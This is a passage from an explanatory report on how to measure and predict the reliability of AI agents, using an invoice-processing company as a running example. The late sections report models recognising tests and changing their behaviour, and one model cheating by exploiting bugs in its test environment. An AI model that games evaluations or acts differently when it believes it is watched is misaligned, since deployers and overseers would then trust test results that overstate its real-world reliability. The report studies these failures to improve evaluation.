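They also show that a model's average success rate can rise while it gets worse at some tasks. They compared two versions of the language model Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. One version had received extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On 104 banking-support tasks, that training raised the average success rate from 48% to 62%. The observed rate rose on 69 of the tasks but fell on 28, though chance probably accounts for some of the falls. Across all five kinds of business in the benchmark, the two versions were almost equally likely to solve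 a task at least once in 20 attempts, so the training had mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do some of the time. A company offered a "better" model should therefore ask which of its own tasks the new model does worse.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Most agent benchmarks report one average from a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what that average omits. They surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

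| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome consistency; similarity in the types of action and in their order; variation in cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes or rewording, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
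| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity when it breaks one |

An agent has good *calibration* if it is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. It has good *discrimination* if its stated confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that stated 90% confidence on every invoice and was right on 90% of them would have perfect calibration but no discrimination. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

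Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

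Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the model's *temperature* to zero where the model allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call, and with data in new formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was and had another language model look for broken rules.

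Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The separate measures did not all move together:

- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
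- Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused much more trouble for some models than for others, even when the meaning stayed the same.
- Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but to take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.
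- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind of mistake that worries a company with an invoice agent.

Overall reliability has risen slowly partly because of how it is scored. On the tracker, the least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but still had a reliability score of 0.69, against 0.87 for the best. Its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. It scored 0.92 for robustness, which compares an agent only with its own normal performance. When weak agents start so high, the total has little room to rise, so a flat trend doesn't mean that newer models are no better for users. The individual measures are more informative than the total.

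Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and that the model judging safety makes errors. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The 26 airline tasks are a particularly small sample, so even an agent that never failed on them could still have a failure probability of up to about 11%.

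Figures from this study's preprint need care because it miscalculated outcome consistency, giving zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The final version, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects this and closes three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies online. Its consistency scores are still slightly too high on average, because a few runs can agree by chance. With five runs per task, the second invoice agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

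### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Measures like these are useful until agents are perfectly accurate, because two equally accurate agents can differ in whether they fail on a fixed group of tasks, which the user can learn to avoid, or on different tasks each time. The measures might become unnecessary if models keep getting more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident about everything, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

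For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot score below (2a − 1)^2. That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, but about 0.99 at the 99.7% the company needs before it drops the clerk's checks. The score can hardly distinguish between agents that accurate.

The distinction still matters at that level. Three errors per thousand invoices might fall on suppliers at random, or the agent might pay the same small supplier wrongly every month. Improving accuracy reduces the number of errors but doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones less severe, so the company would still need to measure severity separately.

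### How success falls with task length

The Princeton tests gave agents at most five or ten minutes per task. An agent doing work that would take a person all day has many more chances to go wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a *time horizon* to measure how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

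METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, however long the agent takes.

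*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was harder to measure because the model cheated.

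An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% horizon. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. A manager who heard that it could "do hour-long tasks" would also have needed to know that it failed at about half of them.

The tasks also limit what the horizons mean. A computer could mark all of METR's original tasks automatically, and developers can train models most easily on such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found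 none of the evaluations useful.

Records from real work raise a similar doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reports that the length of research task AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. A company should therefore treat a time horizon as evidence about well-defined software tasks, and would need its own tests before applying it to work such as handling a disputed invoice.

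### A constant chance of failure

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, but a company that wants to stop checking needs to know about 99% or more. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, and that one failure ruins the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

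0.5^(t / T),

where T is the 50% horizon. T then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing 12 hours of work, a 25% chance of completing 24 and a 12.5% chance of completing 36.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This would explain why an agent that can often complete one day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. If it has an independent 50% chance of completing each day's work, it completes both days' work only 25% of the time.

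The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from the formula:

T × ln q / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. So an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

The formula also roughly predicts how long users must wait for reliability. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will complete tasks of any given length 99% of the time about four years after they first reach a 50% success rate. If horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, the wait is about two years. Both estimates assume that the horizons for all success rates grow at the same pace. METR's early data supported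 this at 50% and 80%, but nobody had measured it at 99%.

### A falling chance of failure

Ord noticed that his formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, did not fit the people in METR's data. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the formula predicted a success rate of around 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that allows the hazard rate to change, known as the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

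0.5^((t / T)^k).

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's first model. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model and for people. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* did not clearly improve with capability. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord that his own first model was probably wrong. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the AI models' values cluster around 0.6.

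A lower *k* is good news for very long tasks and bad news for short ones. With a 12-hour horizon and *k* at 0.6, an agent has about a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task, compared with 6% if the hazard rate is constant. At the other end of the curve, the horizon for a success rate *q* becomes

T × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k),

which shrinks very quickly as *q* approaches 1.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard (k = 1) | Longest task, falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
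|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds |

At the 99.7% success rate that the invoice company needs, an agent could handle tasks that take a person up to about three minutes if the hazard rate is constant, or about five seconds if *k* is 0.6. Invoices aren't software tasks, so neither figure is a forecast for the company's agent. But the figures show that a director learns little from being told that an agent has a 12-hour horizon.

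A value of *k* below 1 does not prove that agents become steadier as they work. Hamilton's model uses success rates on tasks of different lengths, without data on when an agent goes wrong within a task. Ord had pointed out that some tasks may be harder per minute of work than others. If so, the hazard rate could be constant within each task and still appear to fall when an analyst pools the tasks, because the tasks on which agents last a long time are mostly the easier ones.

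The two explanations call for different responses, as the two invoice agents did. If a few short tasks are unusually hard, the company can look for what they have in common and keep similar tasks away from the agent. If the agent is equally prone to early mistakes on every task, withholding certain tasks won't help, and the company must catch the mistakes some other way.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

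METR's own curve is a third candidate, and it fits the data about as well as Hamilton's. Of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared, his curve fitted seven better and METR's fitted the other seven better, with METR's slightly ahead overall. But the two curves agree closely only where success rates are between about 20% and 80%. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on the Weibull curve. For the agent in the table, that would mean about 12 minutes instead of 37 seconds.

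Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that the data don't settle which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Even if the Weibull curve is right, the 99% horizon in the table lengthens from 37 seconds to six and a half minutes as *k* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a range within Hamilton's estimates for the leading models.

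All of these smooth curves may be unreliable for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If an agent's success rate is almost the same on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a tiny change in that rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

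More data on short tasks would help, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failure rates are around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 largely independent tasks. Even ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, which is more than the total number of tasks in Fithian's analysis.

The invoice company can avoid the extrapolation by testing its agent on about a thousand of its own invoices. This becomes much more expensive as tasks get longer. 299 tasks that would each take a skilled person 12 hours add up to nearly 3,600 hours of human work, and someone still has to judge whether the agent did each one correctly.

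## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tested

A test on a thousand of the company's own invoices gives a failure rate for the mix of invoices in that test. If the mix changes, the rate changes, even though the agent is the same. The company may also want to give the agent a kind of work that no test included. It then needs a reason to think that success on the tested tasks is evidence about the new ones.

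### When the mix changes

Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of routine invoices wrong and 5% of disputed ones, where the supplier and the company disagree about the price or the quantity. In a normal month 1% of invoices are disputed, so the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%,

which is about half the 0.31% below which the company can drop the clerk's checks. Then a large supplier changes its price list, and 10% of invoices are disputed. The failure rate becomes

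0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

Unchecked payments now earn the company about $8 per invoice, while checked ones would earn $12.50. Paying without checks stops being the best choice once disputes exceed about 4.3% of invoices. The agent still handles each kind of invoice as it did before, so a manager watching only that would see no change.

The agent fails on 5% of disputed invoices, which is above the company's 3.6% limit for using it at all, so it shouldn't handle them even in a normal month. The low average hides this, as in the earlier example of foreign suppliers. If the company can recognise disputed invoices on arrival and send them to the clerk, their share of the total no longer affects whether it can rely on the agent for the rest.

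A random sample from a normal month would probably miss the agent's weakness on disputes. Only about ten of 958 invoices would be disputed, and an agent that fails on 5% of disputed invoices has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. Ruling out a failure rate of 3.6% takes 83 disputed invoices without a mistake, and a random sample would need about 8,300 invoices to contain that many. Testers need far fewer invoices if they deliberately include extra disputed ones, then weight the results by each type of invoice's share of real work.

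### Combining results when the mix is uncertain

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build this weighting into a statistical model called HIP-LLM. They divide a language model's work into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. The success rate for a domain is

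p = Ω₁θ₁ + Ω₂θ₂ + …,

where each θ is the success rate in one subdomain and each Ω is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks. A second weighted sum combines the domains into an overall rate.

Some subdomains will have few test results, so HIP-LLM estimates each subdomain's success rate partly from results in the domain's other subdomains. It assumes that these rates scatter around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the amount of scatter from all the domain's results. The estimate for a subdomain with thousands of tests stays close to its observed rate, while the estimate for one with ten tests moves toward the average. HIP-LLM doesn't share results between domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reason that coding and law draw on largely different skills, so failures in one are weak evidence about the other.

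Borrowing makes sense for Python and C++, but it could mislead the invoice company. If the director treats routine and disputed invoices as subdomains of one domain and tests 2,000 routine invoices and ten disputed ones, the routine results will tend to raise the estimate of the agent's performance on disputed invoices, where it is actually 50 times worse. She could build an assumption of large differences between subdomains into the model, but only if she already suspected one.

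HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method, so it also requires an estimate of the failure rate made before the tests. It accepts a range of these prior estimates and returns a range of updated ones. Suppose the agent fails on two of 40 disputed invoices. Before the test, one adviser expected a failure rate of 2% and another expected 10%, each as firmly as if they had already seen 20 such invoices. In a simplified version of the method, the first adviser's estimate after the test is 4.0% and the second's is 6.7%. Both are above 3.6%, so the advisers can agree to keep the agent away from disputes without settling who was right at the start. If the two estimates had fallen on opposite sides of 3.6%, the director would have needed more tests.

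The shares of each kind of task can be fixed numbers or, if nobody is sure how people will use the system, probability distributions. The choice matters because HIP-LLM measures reliability as the chance of completing the next *n* tasks without any failure. Suppose a month is equally likely to have 1% disputes or 10%. The average failure rate is then 0.37%, which is all the director needs to calculate average costs. But the chance of paying 1,000 invoices without a mistake is about 22.5% with 1% disputes and 0.3% with 10%, which averages to about 11%. Using the average failure rate instead would have given her 2.5%.

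HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, as they might be if each one started in a new chat with no memory of the last. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools need a different kind of model. For example, an invoice agent that stores a supplier's new bank details from a fraudulent email could send that supplier's payments to the wrong account for months. For a domain with no test results, HIP-LLM can only return the opinion that the assessor put in.

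### Rating tasks by what they demand

To predict success on a new kind of task, researchers need to describe old and new tasks in the same terms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) proposes a way to do this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

They first rate each task on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a story in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. They also record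 a nineteenth number for how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

The levels are meant to be widely spaced. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues based each level on how many people it would take to be 95% sure that at least one could answer. Level 2 takes about 100 people, and level 3 about 1,000.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following written rubrics with examples for every level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and discussed them until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

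To measure what particular models can do, Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models answer the questions. For each model and scale, they kept the questions with no higher rating on any other scale, calculated the share that the model got right at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises. The model's *ability* on that scale is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 18 abilities make up its *ability profile*.

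Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. This figure is as easy to misread as a 50% time horizon, since the model would still fail about half the questions at level 4.3. But unlike an average score, an ability doesn't change when a test includes more hard questions, because the curve behind it depends on the share the model gets right at each level. Llama got 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions behind its figure right. If the testers added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The invoice company's overall failure rate, like an average score, would change with the mix of tasks.

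Finally, Zhou and colleagues train a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, for each model. It learns which combinations of the 19 ratings tend to accompany correct answers. Given a new question's ratings, it estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.

They also tried a formula that needs no training. For each scale, it takes the model's ability *a* and the task's demand *d*, calculates

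1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

and then combines the results for all the scales into a kind of average. If ability and demand are equal, the result for that scale is 50%, and if ability is two levels higher, it is 88%. To reach the invoice company's 99.7%, an ability would have to exceed the demand by almost six levels. The best version of the formula ranked likely successes above likely failures fairly well, but its stated probabilities were wrong by about 11 percentage points on average.

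### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues compared the trained predictor with two others that work from the question's text. One was another random forest, which used word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other was a small Llama model trained to read each question and predict success.

The researchers ran three tests, each harder than the last. In the first, the predictors had already seen other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the researchers withheld whole tasks, and in the third they withheld whole benchmarks. The first number in each cell below is discrimination, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second number is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models,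 weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor faced | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84; 1.1 points | 0.81; 3.2 points | 0.84; 4.3 points |
| New tasks | 0.81; 2.2 points | 0.74; 4.7 points | 0.79; 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75; 3.7 points | 0.48; 11.4 points | 0.69; 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were better calibrated than the trained Llama but no better at ranking. Their advantage was larger on unfamiliar material. The word vectors did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with a score of 0.39 when predicting Llama-3.1-405B. Apparently, wording that was associated with success in some benchmarks was associated with failure in others, so a company shouldn't assume its agent can handle a new document just because its wording resembles that of earlier ones.

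Forecasts deteriorated most for the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, because o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, leaving too few failures at the top of the scales to learn from. That shortage would be worse for today's models. The researchers suggest adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

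Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the *Nature* paper, claims "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in its summary, *ADeLe*. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is the discrimination score for forecasts of GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, not the share of those forecasts that were correct. Even a true accuracy of 88% would be only 17 percentage points better than forecasting success every time, because GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right.

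Some of the predictive power also comes from how people write tests. A predictor using only the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks. Guessability matters a great deal when many questions are multiple choice, but processing invoices isn't multiple choice. The problem is limited, because the same predictor scored only 0.64 on new benchmarks, and one using all the other ratings scored 0.73, almost as high as with the full set.

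The calibration errors are small for a forecast but large enough to change the invoice company's decision. Suppose the predictor gives the agent a 98% chance of success on a new kind of invoice, which would justify using the agent with checks. The average error on new benchmarks was 3.7 points, so the real figure could be about 94%, in which case the company shouldn't use the agent. It could equally be close to 100%, in which case the company could drop the checks.

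These figures are also for single text questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a modest number of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to events, as an agent's work does. They don't report how accurately their method predicts whether an agent will complete a job with many steps. The method might not be easy to apply to agents, because it rates a task as the user sets it, whereas an agent partly creates its own later tasks. For example, if an agent opens the wrong purchase order at the start, the rest of the job becomes harder, and no rating made in advance would reflect that.

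### Ability profiles at work

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They asked 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to customer care, which mental capabilities their main activities needed. For each activity, an employee designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five most essential capabilities. The researchers would ideally have rated real workplace tasks on the same scales as the test questions, but they judged this impractical because few jobs have a ready collection of tasks to rate and employees could hardly rate everything they do.

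Separately, the study estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from their answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions' demands on 18 capabilities. The study dropped two of these capabilities because the two models' ratings agreed too poorly. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which an agent needs to follow up on an unanswered email. The other 16 were often needed for the same questions, so the study merged them into eight.

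The suitability score for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of a system's capabilities, with the employees' points as weights. Prunty and colleagues stress that the score is comparative and not a probability of success. It also doesn't show whether the system is good enough at each capability the job requires. For example, a system with a level of 100 on capabilities that carry 90% of the weight, and a level of 1 on the remaining capability, would still score 63. If that last capability is noticing that a supplier has disputed the price, the agent will pay disputed invoices despite its respectable score.

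The six systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, but the workplace activities mostly drew on a common core of capabilities. The scores may therefore not distinguish very sharply between office tasks. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose which tasks to pilot, and compare them to an aptitude test that shortlists job candidates but doesn't replace a probationary period.

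### Whether success on one task is evidence about another

Methods for predicting an AI system's performance on untested tasks assume that it can be inferred from performance on tested ones. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a high jumper: anyone who knows that she can clear two metres can predict that she will clear any lower bar and fail at three metres. Language models are less predictable. Zhou and colleagues note that they may solve very difficult college mathematics but struggle with some basic arithmetic. The post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* adds that systems capable of advanced mathematics may have trouble playing Pokémon. People's guesses about where a model will succeed are therefore a poor substitute for testing.

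Some of this unevenness becomes predictable when each task has several ratings instead of one. In the ADeLe results, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason step by step did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. A small model that has learned to reason from a larger one may therefore solve a hard puzzle but not know a simple fact. Separate scores for reasoning and knowledge would predict this, but ranking questions by how hard people find them would not. Pokémon may be a similar case, since playing it depends more on keeping track of a long game than on difficult thought. Microsoft similarly notes that one model can score above 90% or below 15% on tests of "reasoning", depending on how much the test demands.

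Other failures remain unpredictable because two tasks can have identical ratings and different results. For instance, most of one model's mistakes on Kim and colleagues' juggling problem came with 2/7, which no scale of mental demands would distinguish from 3/7. Zhou and colleagues accept in their supplement that two very similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if the model answers them differently. Lucky guesses and memorised answers add to the noise. The fitted curves for weak models also start well below 100% at the lowest level, so these models can fail questions that demand almost nothing.

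So the assumption holds as a tendency. The score of 0.75 on new benchmarks means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranked them correctly three times in four. That is useful for deciding where to try a model. But the invoice company needs fewer than about three failures in a thousand, and a few oddities like the 2/7 problem could account for all the failures at that rate.

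### Outside the tested range

The further new work is from the tests, the less a deployer can infer about it from the results. If only the mix of invoices has changed, and the company has a separate failure rate for each kind, it can recalculate the overall rate with some confidence. If the kind of invoice is new but makes similar demands to kinds the agent has handled well, the company can justify a trial in which the clerk checks every payment. To justify dropping the checks, it would need about a thousand tests on the new kind without a failure.

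For tasks more demanding than any in the tests, the forecasts have no measurements at those levels to support them. A random forest trained only on questions up to level 5 will predict much the same chance of success on a level-7 question as on a level-5 one. The S-shaped curves keep falling, but partly because Zhou and colleagues assumed that success reaches zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight in fitting each curve.

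A deployer can keep a task away from an agent on fairly weak evidence that it will fail, but needs strong evidence that it will succeed to let it work unchecked. If the invoice company wrongly predicts failure, it loses a $20 saving on that invoice, far less than each wrong payment it could let through by wrongly predicting success. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictors to reject tasks in advance when failure would do harm. More simply, the company could pass to the clerk any invoice whose ratings fall outside the range it has tested. This would stop an invoice in an unfamiliar legal dispute, but not one that looks familiar and contains the equivalent of a 2/7.

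## Systems that behave differently when tested

The calculations so far assume that an agent handles a test invoice the way it would handle a real one. Engineers can safely assume the same of a brake pad, but a language model can sometimes recognize a test, perhaps because every supplier has a made-up name or the delivery notes contradict each other. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If it changes what the agent does, good test results may not predict how the agent will handle real invoices.

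### What recognition does to the numbers

Suppose the agent fails with probability q₁ when it takes a task for a test and q₂ when it doesn't. It takes a share *r* of test tasks for tests, and a share *s* of real tasks, since real work can look artificial too. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the failure rate in testing is

r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₂,

and the failure rate in use is

s × q₁ + (1 − s) × q₂.

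The rate in use is higher than the rate in testing by

(r − s) × (q₂ − q₁).

This gap is zero if the agent is as likely to suspect a test during real tasks as during test tasks, or if that suspicion doesn't change how it does the task.

Suppose the invoice agent recognises 90% of test invoices and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. It fails on 0.1% of the invoices it takes for tests and on 1% of the others. Its failure rate is therefore 0.19% in testing but about 0.96% in use. In 10,000 tests the director would expect about 19 mistakes, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.28%. In 100,000 tests she would expect 190, and the bound would fall to 0.21%. The extra tests make her more certain of the failure rate in testing, which is only about a fifth of the rate in use. Both bounds are below her 0.31% threshold, so she would drop the clerk's checks and earn about $0.70 per invoice instead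 of $11.

Anyone who knew which tests the agent had failed to recognise as tests could count only those. They would then need to run about 9,600 tests to get 958 useful ones.

### How often models recognise tests

Most tests are easy for models to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues in its written reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

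A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested without being asked. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this in OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of safety-test runs in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% while OpenAI was training it to solve hard problems, before any safety training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the rate roughly doubled in another model after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Training a model to be more capable therefore seems to be enough to make it mention tests unprompted.

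A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions is a poor way to measure recognition. When the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and its predecessor 12.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor. A tester who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

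There is strong evidence that leading models can recognise ordinary tests. Recognising a test doesn't imply bad intent, since noticing that a question looks like an exam question takes little more than having read a lot of exams.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is more mixed on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism* cites experiments in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. These edits changed how often models acted covertly in the study by Apollo and OpenAI, but had little effect on the answers of several models with publicly available weights.

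*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two closely related Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier trials. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well, which is different from the model working out for itself that it is being tested.

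Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings, both in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

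Success depended most on what the models guessed the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a director can't correct for agents recognizing tests simply by assuming that they always do a little worse in real use.

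### Exploiting the scoring

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

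| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
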